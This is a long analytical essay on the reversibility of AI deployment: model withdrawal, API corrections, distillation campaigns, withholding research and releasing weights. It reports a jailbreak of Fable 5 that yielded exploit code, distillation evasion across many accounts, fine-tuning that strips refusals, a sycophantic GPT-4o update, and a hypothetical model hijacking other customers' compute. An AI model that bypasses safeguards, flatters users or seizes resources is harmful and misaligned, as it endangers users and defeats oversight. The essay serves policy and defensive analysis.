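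A model's access can also grow between OpenAI's two reviews. A company might approve a model for staff use and later let it change live systems as well as read them, and that second step may matter more than the approval. The table of what a model can reach suggests points for further reviews, especially when a model first becomes able to send something outside the company or change infrastructure. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the idea back into training, proposing that structured safety documentation be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

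A company that reviews its own models may judge them too favourably or recognise a change too late. Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of automated research is an example. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is supposed to give a company time to prepare while the risk is still low, and each month of delay adds to the research progress that it can't reverse.

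Outside assessors can catch such errors if they see how a company uses its models internally, which tests through a public interface don't show. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends giving independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. They would examine at least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and the models' alignment, and would publish detailed reports at least every quarter. These assessors could find weak permissions or logs before an incident, but the company's own monitoring would have to catch the incident itself, because quarterly reports are too slow for something like the Hugging Face intrusion, which lasted four and a half days.

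## Giving outsiders access through an API

A developer that sells access to a model can still withdraw that access, however many customers it has. When requests pass through the developer's own servers, it can refuse them, and it can change or remove the model for everyone overnight without the customers' help. If a partner runs the servers, the developer needs the partner's cooperation. In either case, it can't take back answers that customers already have.

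### From blocking one user to full withdrawal

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes what a developer can do when a released model proves dangerous, adapting methods that security teams use against cyberattacks. It sorts the possible corrections into five groups, from limits on particular users to a complete shutdown. It also discusses returning to an earlier version, both as a possible remedy and as a backup for customers who lose access. This option has its own row in the table below because it isn't one of the five groups.

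| Correction | Example | What the developer needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Limit users | Block an account, or keep access only for an approved list | Reliable information about who the users are |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour | Usage counts, and a way to link accounts that belong to one person |
| Limit features | Filter dangerous answers, or stop customers from training the model further | Tested filters, and features that staff can switch off separately |
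| Limit uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or stop the model from using other software | A policy that customers have accepted, and checks on what they do |
| Return to an earlier version | Send requests to last month's model | The earlier weights, chips to run them, and evidence that the old version lacks the fault |
| Withdraw the model | Remove it from sale, or cut power to its servers | Contracts that allow it, and backup plans for critical customers |

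Milder corrections require the developer to know more about users. A developer can easily block a paying customer, but it may know nothing about the people who use an app the customer built on the model. Full withdrawal requires almost no information about users, but it affects all of them, including those who did nothing wrong.

Withdrawing a model could seriously harm some customers, for example an emergency service that uses it to sort calls. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to agree with these customers in advance on a backup, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. They also suggest adding exceptions to contracts that guarantee a minimum level of service, so that developers don't feel pressure to bring back a dangerous model early.

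Someone must also have the authority to act. In one invented scenario, a model starts hijacking other customers' requests at night to get more computing power. An automatic limit cuts off most users, but the problem continues for the few who still have access. The chief executive is asleep, so the head of the security team follows a written plan and shuts the model down. Automatic limits act faster than people, but a limit that is too strict will interrupt customers needlessly, and staff who see too many false alarms may start to ignore them.

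### How quickly companies have withdrawn models

| Model | Time in public use | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's chatbot Tay (2016) | 16 hours | Microsoft abandoned it |
| Meta's Galactica (2022) | 3 days | Meta did not reopen the demonstration |
| An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o (April 2025) | 3 days | OpenAI restored the previous version in about 24 hours |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT (August 2025) | 15 months | Paying users had it back within a week |
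| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 3 days | It returned after 19 days with a new filter |

O'Brien and colleagues point out that Tay and Galactica were easy to withdraw because few customers depended on them, and worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that many other products rely on.

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on 27 April the company changed the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, spreading the change over about 24 hours to keep the service stable.

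OpenAI could easily roll back the update because it was only days old, so few people could have come to depend on it, and the company still had the previous version. OpenAI took longer to notice the fault than to fix it. Its automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had gone well, and it released the update even though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can first offer the model through an API to find such faults while it can still correct them.

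Four months later, on 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT without notice, although business customers could still use GPT-4o through the API. Many users protested. Some had arranged their work around the model, and others had treated it as a companion. The next day the chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that paying subscribers could keep using GPT-4o.

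OpenAI could reverse this decision quickly because GPT-4o was still running for API customers. If OpenAI had withdrawn the model because it was dangerous, the company would have faced the same protests without being able to restore it. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, it gave about two weeks' notice and reported that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. Notice makes a retirement easier for users, but a developer can't give two weeks' notice in an emergency.

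### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US government ordered it to suspend access for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order also covered Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, which Anthropic had given to a few trusted partners for defence against cyberattacks. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers.

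The government had asked for a limit on certain users, which is in principle one of the mildest corrections. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It therefore had to use the strongest correction, and American customers lost access too.

Within three days, businesses had started to depend on the model. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) describes running sessions that failed and teams that had spent the week building Fable 5 into their work. New requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which reduced the disruption. Customers who had designed their systems to work with either model presumably lost the least.

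The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected US organisations on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, but the service was slightly different. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and answers, to block the technique that had worried the government. The classifier stops that technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained days later that the model's performance had declined.

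Whether the suspension was justified depends mainly on what the technique made possible. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that much weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If so, the suspension prevented very little harm. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe releases, but under a transparent legal process. It argued that recalling models over such narrow findings would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

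The government had a reasonable case for starting with a short suspension. Officials could lift it later, but nobody could undo a successful cyberattack, so they needed less evidence than they would for a permanent ban. That case weakens each day the suspension lasts, because testers can use the time to check the original concern. Anthropic ran the comparison with weaker models itself and had a commercial interest in the result. Government testers agreed that the model's safeguards were extremely strong, but that doesn't show how much the technique added to what other models could do.

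Restricting a model before anyone depends on it is easier than restricting it afterward. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Customers who have never had the model may be disappointed, but they have no running systems that depend on it.

### Models on other companies' servers

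Many customers reach a model through a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. If the cloud company runs the model in its own data centers, the developer needs its help to change or withdraw it. The State of AI reported that during the Fable 5 suspension, Amazon's and Microsoft's services lost the model at the same time as Anthropic's own. Their customers got it back slightly later, because Anthropic reopened its own products first.

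O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to keep a record of every organisation that hosts a model or holds its weights, and to agree on shutdown procedures with each of them. A cloud company can also cut off a model that the developer has failed to stop, because it controls the computers.

A model on an isolated government network is much harder to withdraw. In 2024 Microsoft installed a version of GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies on a network with no connection to the internet. Nobody outside such a network can monitor the model's use or command it to stop. The developer has to ask the customer's staff to remove the model and trust that they have. Staff may still call this API access because users inside the agency send requests to a server, but the developer's position is closer to that of a company that has handed over a copy of the weights. Before installation, the developer should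 settle in the contract who will remove the model and how quickly.

### Legal powers to withdraw a model

The US government stopped Fable 5 with export controls, a power it normally uses to restrict what foreigners can buy. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose. The order was fast, but it targeted nationality rather than dangerous uses, and the letter Anthropic received didn't explain the security concern in detail.

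Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. A company that ignores a request can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

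The Act distinguishes withdrawal, which stops a system from reaching new customers, from recall, which takes it back from existing customers or disables their use of it. A developer that hosts its own model can do both by refusing all requests, but recalling a model installed on customers' computers requires their cooperation.

Before it requests a measure, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the company, which can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. This lets both sides look for a milder solution than withdrawal. The dialogue is probably too slow for an emergency that unfolds over hours, so the company's own ability to stop the model remains the main protection.

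Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to take these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

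Rozen (2026) reports in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* that the department could step in during a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action its developer didn't intend. The definition clearly fits OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face. It fits the Fable 5 case less well, because people had deliberately got around the safeguards. Lawmakers would need to decide whether a model's answer to such a person counts as an unintended action. If it doesn't, the government might have to keep using export controls for misuse.

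### What withdrawal can't take back

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containing an incident from fixing its cause. If someone uses a model to design a dangerous pathogen, the developer can close the account and change the model so that it refuses similar requests. If the person has already circulated the design, containment has failed, but the fix still helps prevent the next case.

Ordinary use leaves lasting effects too. OpenAI could replace the flattering GPT-4o update, but it couldn't reverse decisions that people had made on the model's advice while the update was live. If 100 million people had used it and one in 100,000 had acted on harmful advice, 1,000 people would have been affected. The developer may never learn who was affected, because people rarely tell the company when they end a relationship or stop taking a medicine.

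Customers also keep the model's answers, which may include software, documents and training data. Other developers can use this data for distillation, and withdrawing the original model doesn't remove the abilities their models gained.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains its own model, the student, to imitate a stronger one, the teacher. With only API access, the process usually has five steps:

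1. The developer chooses an ability, such as fixing software, and prepares many prompts that require it.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers.
3. It discards bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
4. It adjusts the student's weights so that, given the same prompts, the student becomes more likely to produce the teacher's answers.
5. It tests the student, finds its weaknesses and prepares new prompts for them.

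Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model in violation of its terms of use, often through false accounts.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their own models on Claude's outputs. According to Just Security, Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 670 exchanges per account, few enough for many of the accounts to pass for ordinary customers. The exchanges probably cost very little compared with developing a leading model. At an assumed 2,000 tokens per exchange and 25 dollars per million tokens, 16 million exchanges would cost 800,000 dollars.

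On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that it names six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three Anthropic had accused. The agencies wrote that these companies had used billions of tokens across millions of exchanges with American models since at least late 2024. The agencies also accuse Moonshot of distilling 18 models, including Fable 5, to train its Kimi models.

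The companies allegedly spread their requests across many accounts, cloud providers and resellers, some of which remove customers' identifying information. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* adds that when a provider blocked one route, the operators automatically switched to another. Blocking an account, the mildest correction, therefore does little against a well-organised campaign. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies answered requests for comment.

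### How much ability distillation transfers

According to *NSA, FBI & CISA Issue Advisory on China-Based AI Distillation Campaigns* (Edwards, 2026), the agencies believe that distillation narrows the performance gap with American models and lowers research and computing costs. They describe it as the core of the six companies' development strategy and argue that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of data obtained this way. But these companies also have skilled researchers and methods of their own, and nobody has publicly measured how much of their progress came from distillation.

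DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model shows what distillation can do under good conditions. DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, mostly written by R1. On a difficult school mathematics competition, R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems, and a smaller model with 32 billion weights solved 72.6 percent. The same small model solved 47 percent when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning without R1's answers. Distillation closed nearly four-fifths of the gap between that result and R1's.

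An outside company would probably get less from each answer than DeepSeek did. DeepSeek could train its student models on R1's full reasoning, but American developers usually hide most of their models' reasoning from customers. Distillers try to recover it, and the September advisory describes prompts that ask a model to narrate the reasoning behind an answer it has already given. In October the security company Xint reported a flaw in OpenAI's systems that let researchers move reasoning between models, which could make distillation cheaper (Townsend, 2026, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*).

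Losing API access wouldn't remove what a company's models have already learned from a competitor's answers. If the company publishes their weights, as Moonshot does with its Kimi models, other people can use those abilities too. The company would still need new answers to keep up with each new model from its competitor. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

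A developer would have to withdraw a model very quickly to stop another company from distilling some of its abilities. Suppose a company has 24,000 accounts ready, and each sends 200 prompts a day. It would collect 4.8 million answers a day, and would reach 800,000, the number of examples DeepSeek used, in four hours. Fable 5 was available for three days before its suspension. Withdrawing a model within days can prevent a great deal of misuse, but it may come too late to prevent distillation.

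Developers therefore have to detect distillation while it is happening. The agencies recommend better detection and more information sharing between companies. They also suggest that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, which would spoil the training data. The Next Web objects that every mistaken suspicion would give an ordinary customer worse answers without their knowledge. A customer whose account is blocked by mistake can complain and get it back, but one who unknowingly receives altered answers may build them into software or decisions that the provider can't easily correct later.

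## Publishing methods and results

By publishing how it built a model, a developer can let others reproduce the model's abilities without access to the model itself. Unlike API access, which a company can cut off in seconds, this knowledge can't be taken back once people have read the paper. Some publications reveal much more than others.

Nick Bostrom named the general problem in *Information Hazards* (2011). An information hazard is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

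### What a publication gives away

Bostrom distinguished hazards by the form the information takes. Detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, can be dangerous, but so can a general idea. Even a demonstration can help imitators. After the first atomic bomb, other governments knew that a bomb programme could succeed.

An AI method can become public at four levels. The table uses the example of a company that has found a way to train a model with half the usual computing.

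| What outsiders learn | What the company has disclosed | What a copier still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| That the result is possible | The model's quality and its cost | Find a method, knowing that one exists |
| The general idea | The saving came from changing the order of the training data | Work out the details by experiment |
| The full recipe | The exact order, the settings and the scale | Write the software and get it to work |
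| The working code | The software itself | Run it on enough chips and data |

Suppose a rival team has ten plausible directions to explore, each takes a month, and one of them works. A team that gives up after three failures has a 30 percent chance of finding the method. If it knows that a method exists, it has a reason to continue, and will need five and a half months on average. If it also knows the general idea, it can start with the right direction and finish in one month.

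A company can unintentionally disclose a method by releasing a product that uses it. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) uses the term "observability" for how easily outsiders can infer a method from a product. Anyone who uses a model that reasons before it answers can see roughly what its developer has done, but a subtle training trick may leave no trace in a model's answers.

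### Whether publishing helps attackers or defenders

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argued that openness is mostly good in the short run because more people benefit from existing methods. In the long run, it may shrink the leading developer's advantage, leaving it less room to slow down for safety. He was more supportive of openness about safety techniques, which help careful developers and speed up the race less.

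Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe looked at misuse in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). Security researchers often publish software flaws because doing so helps defenders more than attackers, and Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether AI researchers could assume the same. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A publication reaches both attackers and defenders.
2. Attackers gain only if they would not have found the knowledge anyway and are able to use it.
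3. Defenders gain only if a fix exists and they can get it to the people who need it.
4. Publishing therefore reduces harm when the defenders' gain is larger than the attackers'.

Software flaws often pass this test, because attackers may already know about the flaw and the company can send a fix to millions of computers within days. AI research is less likely to pass. If someone publishes a better way to generate persuasive false news, no one can send out a fix, because the weakness is in how people judge what they read.

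The argument is sound, but it is hard to apply because nobody can observe what attackers would have discovered without the publication. It also covers only misuse. A paper that helps defenders more than attackers may still shorten a careful company's lead, which was Bostrom's concern. Finally, it does not account for differences among attackers, since a foreign intelligence agency may already have a method that a criminal gang would never find.

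### How soon others arrive anyway

The time that publishing a method saves a rival is roughly R − P, where R is the time the rival would need to find the method alone and P is the time it needs after reading the publication. If the rival would have found the method in four months and needs one month to apply the paper, publishing saves it three months. The saving can't exceed R, which is four months in this example.

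OpenAI's o1 is the best-known example. On 12 September 2024 the company released a preview of the model, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI published test scores and charts showing that the model improved with more training and more time to reason, but it kept the training method secret and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. On 20 November DeepSeek previewed a model that worked in a similar way. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1's release, DeepSeek published R1 with its weights and a paper describing its method. Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

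R1 also shows how much more others can do with a full published method than with scores alone. Rivals took months to develop a working method after seeing o1's scores. Within days of DeepSeek's paper, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced the effect in a very small model on a number puzzle, using about 30 dollars of computing.

The 130 days are an imperfect measure of R. They start when OpenAI showed publicly that the approach worked, and a rival that had not seen this might have taken longer. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs. If DeepSeek did, some of its speed came from distillation rather than rediscovery.

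The case can also mislead because it usually takes less time for some company to find a method than for a particular rival to find it. Suppose six companies each have an independent 8 percent chance of finding a method in any month. The chance that at least one finds it within four months is 1 − 0.92^24, or about 86 percent, but the chance that a given company does is only 28 percent. Secrecy therefore still holds back most rivals after the first rediscovery, unless the company that rediscovers the method publishes it, as DeepSeek did.

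Publishing a method saves the most time for the weakest groups, which might never find it alone, but many of them couldn't use it either. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training recipe is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, though a thief could sell it to someone who has them. Methods for improving a finished model need few resources. A small team could apply one to a model it had downloaded, so publishing such a method may save dangerous groups years rather than months.

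RAND's figures also help estimate how much a company gives away by publishing a method. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed for language models to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a method that halves the computing needed for training is equivalent to eight months of the field's ordinary progress, and one that cuts it by 10 percent is equivalent to about five weeks. A developer could reasonably publish the second method without much thought.

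In 2026 the leading companies made similar discoveries at almost the same time. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies did not give the dates or say whether the weaknesses were the same. But VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that at least three companies, including Google to a lesser extent, had told the US government of unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics involved. If three companies can get that far within months of each other, others with comparable models probably can too. A method found by a general-purpose model may have a particularly short R, because a rival needs only a similarly capable model and the idea of asking it.

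### Why methods are harder to protect than weights

Limits on outgoing data can delay the theft of a 2-terabyte file for months, but they don't protect a method, which a researcher can remember or write on a page of notes. A page holds about 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits, and takes about a fortieth of a second to send over a connection limited to 1 megabit a second.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways an attacker could obtain a company's methods. Most could also be used to steal weights. Six apply only to methods, including learning them from former employees, drawing out technical details in conversation, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The 20 experts RAND consulted in 2025 were most worried about human sources. They thought even an amateur could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords or what former employees know. An employee who changes jobs may not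 realise that something they know is a secret.

Another new danger is that the company's own AI coding assistant, if it has access to all the company's code, may reveal a secret technique to an employee who isn't allowed to see it.

RAND proposes five security levels for methods, matched to the same five kinds of attacker as its levels for weights.

| Level | Examples of added protection | Effect on research |
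|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitoring of important computers, private copies of AI tools for internal tests | Very little |
| 2 | Sensitive work shared only with teams that need it, exit procedures for departing staff | Very little |
| 3 | Formal compartments with separate confidentiality agreements, spot checks on staff | Noticeable |
| 4 | Two-person access, soundproof rooms, strict rules on foreign travel, false details planted to trace leaks | Changes how the company works |
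| 5 | No remote work, separate staff for the most secret compartments, living quarters on site | Severe |

The central idea is to divide knowledge into compartments so that no employee knows everything. This limits the damage one person can do, but it can also slow progress, because AI researchers often advance by combining ideas from different teams. The experts disagreed mainly about whether the protection was worth the slower progress. RAND leaves each company to decide which methods to protect this way.

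A thief can run stolen weights immediately, but they become outdated. A stolen method must first be used to train a model, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide a model's training. Someone who had stolen the technique before its publication could have used it to improve each new generation of models.

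Others soon rediscover most methods, which weakens the case for the top levels. It makes little sense to house researchers on site for years to protect a method that rivals will find within months. A company has more reason to do so for the few methods that give access to a dangerous ability and that others are unlikely to find soon.

### Withholding part of a result

Companies can also publish a finding but withhold what others would need to reproduce it. When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it released only the smallest version and withheld the training code and data. It feared that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

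Withholding the largest GPT-2 model gave OpenAI about six months before others published a version of it. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent graduates of Brown University, released one they had rebuilt from OpenAI's published description, using about 50,000 dollars of computing. OpenAI used the delay to study possible misuse with outside researchers and to build a detector, which recognised about 95 percent of the full model's text. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have helped, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous.

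Staging made the decision partly reversible even though each release was permanent. After each one, OpenAI could still have withheld the next version. A company can also stage research by publishing a result first, the idea some months later and the code last, and stopping if it finds a problem.

Anthropic's redactions to METR's November 2026 assessment followed a similar pattern. Rivals learned from the published conclusion that a large acceleration of AI research was possible, but they learned less about how to achieve it.

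Anthropic can still release the evidence it redacted, but a redaction with no end date can easily become permanent. The company redacted this evidence to avoid helping rivals, a reason that weakens as they catch up, so it could commit to reviewing its redactions every six months.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

Encryption depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve without a key. Much of the internet still uses problems that a large quantum computer could solve, so governments and companies are moving to "post-quantum" standards based on different mathematics. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found affect some of the older cryptography but not the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency.

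The companies told the government first. On 2 December the US National Security Agency called for a faster move to the new standards. Three days later the companies said they had limited access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and would not publish their methods or exact timelines. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, because a customer might otherwise rediscover the weakness by asking the model that found it.

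These steps kept disclosure close to the first level in the table. Attackers learned that a weakness existed outside the post-quantum standards, which narrows the search a little. The disclosure also gave defenders a reason to act. Google and Mozilla sped up their plans, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

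Reports differ on whether the companies paused research as well as withholding results. Unnamed sources in the Geo News story said that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all paused their AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. VandeHei found it unclear whether all three had. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause. The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let it see significant findings first.

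Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, accepts that companies should delay disclosing a discovery that threatens systems in use, but opposes slowing the research itself (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). People trust an encryption method because experts have attacked it for decades without success, so halting the attacks would also stop them from exposing bad methods. She also argues that no country or small group of companies can keep mathematics to itself. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that, and Anthropic and OpenAI cited it with approval in their statement.

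The security expert Christopher Soghoian similarly told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work instead. One of the unnamed sources said the pause set Anthropic back nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. If the 90-day estimate is right and applies to cryptography, a two-month pause uses up two-thirds of the lead.

There is also a reasonable case for a pause. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work, and every new finding adds to what a thief could take. A company that can't yet protect such findings may be right to pause the research for a few weeks while it improves its security. The case for a longer pause is weak because, although the company can resume research at any time, it can't recover the months in which it might have found the next weakness before someone else did.

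On 30 November, Anthropic openly published a different result, a theoretical quantum attack on some of the newer methods, which rely on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. According to Otto (2026) in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, the attack only slightly weakens the mathematics behind two encryption standards. Goldwasser notes that using it would take quantum computers far beyond any that exist. Anthropic's decisions in both cases are consistent with Shevlane and Dafoe's test. Designers can use the lattice result to choose safer settings, and attackers cannot use it yet. The withheld weaknesses concern systems that people still rely on and will need months or years to replace.

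### Telling defenders first

Software researchers have long followed a similar practice. Someone who finds a flaw tells the company privately and publishes the details after an agreed deadline, often 90 days. By then most users have a fix, so the flaw is much less useful to an attacker.

The harm depends on how long attackers have the method before defenders finish replacing the weak system. Suppose attackers need one month to use a published method and five months to find an unpublished one. The table compares a replacement that takes three years with one that takes eight months, both counted from the discovery.

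| Decision | Attackers have the method | Defenders finish | Months of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish, slow replacement | Month 1 | Month 36 | 35 |
| Withhold, slow replacement | Month 5 | Month 36 | 31 |
| Publish, fast replacement | Month 1 | Month 8 | 7 |
| Withhold, fast replacement | Month 5 | Month 8 | 3 |

Faster replacement shortens the exposure by 28 months, compared with four months for secrecy in either case. Withholding a method therefore does little good if defenders don't use the time. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, with critical systems finishing earlier. Smaller organisations with older equipment will probably take much longer, so their exposure will be closer to the top half of the table.

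Replacing the encryption also does not protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored. An attacker who obtains the method in 2028 could read traffic recorded in 2026, so early warning matters most for information that has to stay secret for many years.

The effects of publishing some knowledge cannot be repaired. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, also for RAND, models what happens after a developer first demonstrates a dangerous AI ability. Because the cost of reproducing it tends to fall, restrictions work only for a limited period. Sytsma recommends using that period to build defences and to control the other things an attacker needs, which may stay scarce after the AI ability is common. For a method that helps design a pathogen, these could include laboratory equipment and made-to-order DNA, which suppliers can refuse to sell long after the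 method is public.

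## Releasing the weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with the hardware can run the finished model the same day, whereas a company that only reads about the method still has to build a model with it. Anyone can also keep a copy, run it offline, alter it and pass it on, and the developer can't stop them later.

Corrections that work for a hosted model fail once the weights are released, because downloaded copies send no requests to the developer's servers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models from 2025. When an update made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI could restore the earlier version for everyone. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that was being downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

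The developer also can no longer see how the model is used, including whether a copy is helping a hospital or a criminal group. If the developer finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but each user decides whether to install it, and someone who benefits from the flaw won't.

A release couldn't be undone even if nearly everyone cooperated. If 100,000 people have downloaded a model and 99.9 percent of them delete it on request, 100 copies remain, and any one of them can supply everybody else. A regulator's recall order wouldn't remove those copies either.

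### LLaMA and WizardLM-2

Meta and Microsoft have each tried to restrict a model after outsiders copied its weights. Meta meant to give LLaMA only to researchers, so the leak of its weights was in effect a theft.

| Date in 2023 | What happened to LLaMA |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Meta announced the model, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion weights, and invited researchers to apply for access |
| 3 March | A user of the forum 4chan posted a link for downloading the weights |
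| 10 March | The programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, software that ran the smallest version on a laptop |
| 13 March | Stanford researchers announced Alpaca, a version they had trained to follow instructions for less than 600 dollars |
| Later in March | Meta asked hosting sites to remove copies and download tools |
| 18 July | Meta released its successor, Llama 2, to anyone who accepted the licence |

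Meta had been screening LLaMA's users for a week when a link to the weights appeared on 4chan. Its removal requests made the weights a little harder to find, but the link led to a peer-to-peer network, where each person who downloads a file also supplies it to others, so there was no central copy to delete. The case is good evidence that weights can't be recalled. The leak caused no known disaster, but LLaMA was weak by today's standards, so we can't infer much about the harm a stronger model would do.

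Microsoft researchers released the weights of WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024 and took them down within about a day. They said they had accidentally skipped the toxicity testing that the company's release process required, and promised to release the model again after testing it. But users had already copied the weights and soon uploaded them again from their own accounts. Even the largest version was only about 280 gigabytes, which takes under 40 minutes to download at 1 gigabit a second.

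Microsoft had little legal recourse either. It had released the largest version under the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives users an irrevocable right to copy and share the model. If Microsoft had offered the model only through an API, customers would have lost access for a day or two because of the same oversight.

### How little training removes a safeguard

Developers protect a hosted model partly with filters that check requests and answers, and partly by training it to refuse harmful requests. Someone who has the weights can run the model without the filters. The refusals are harder to avoid because they are part of the weights, but further training can remove them.

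Casper and colleagues report that a few dozen training steps, each on a small batch of harmful examples, have consistently undone even the best methods for making a model refuse requests or forget dangerous knowledge. Researchers often report that their new defences withstand thousands of examples. When other teams attack these defences, the best last several hundred steps. Even several thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

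A model's refusals are easy to remove because the training that produces them mostly changes how the model responds and leaves its knowledge in place. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers can also weaken a model's safeguards without noticing when they train it on ordinary, harmless data.

Only one person needs the skill to alter a model, because everyone else can download the result. Thousands of open-weight text models with deliberately disabled safeguards are already available. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

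### Protection that resists retraining

If further training can bring back what a model has learned to hide, a developer can try to keep the model from learning it at all. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2026) tested this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text, and varied only what a filter had removed from the training data.

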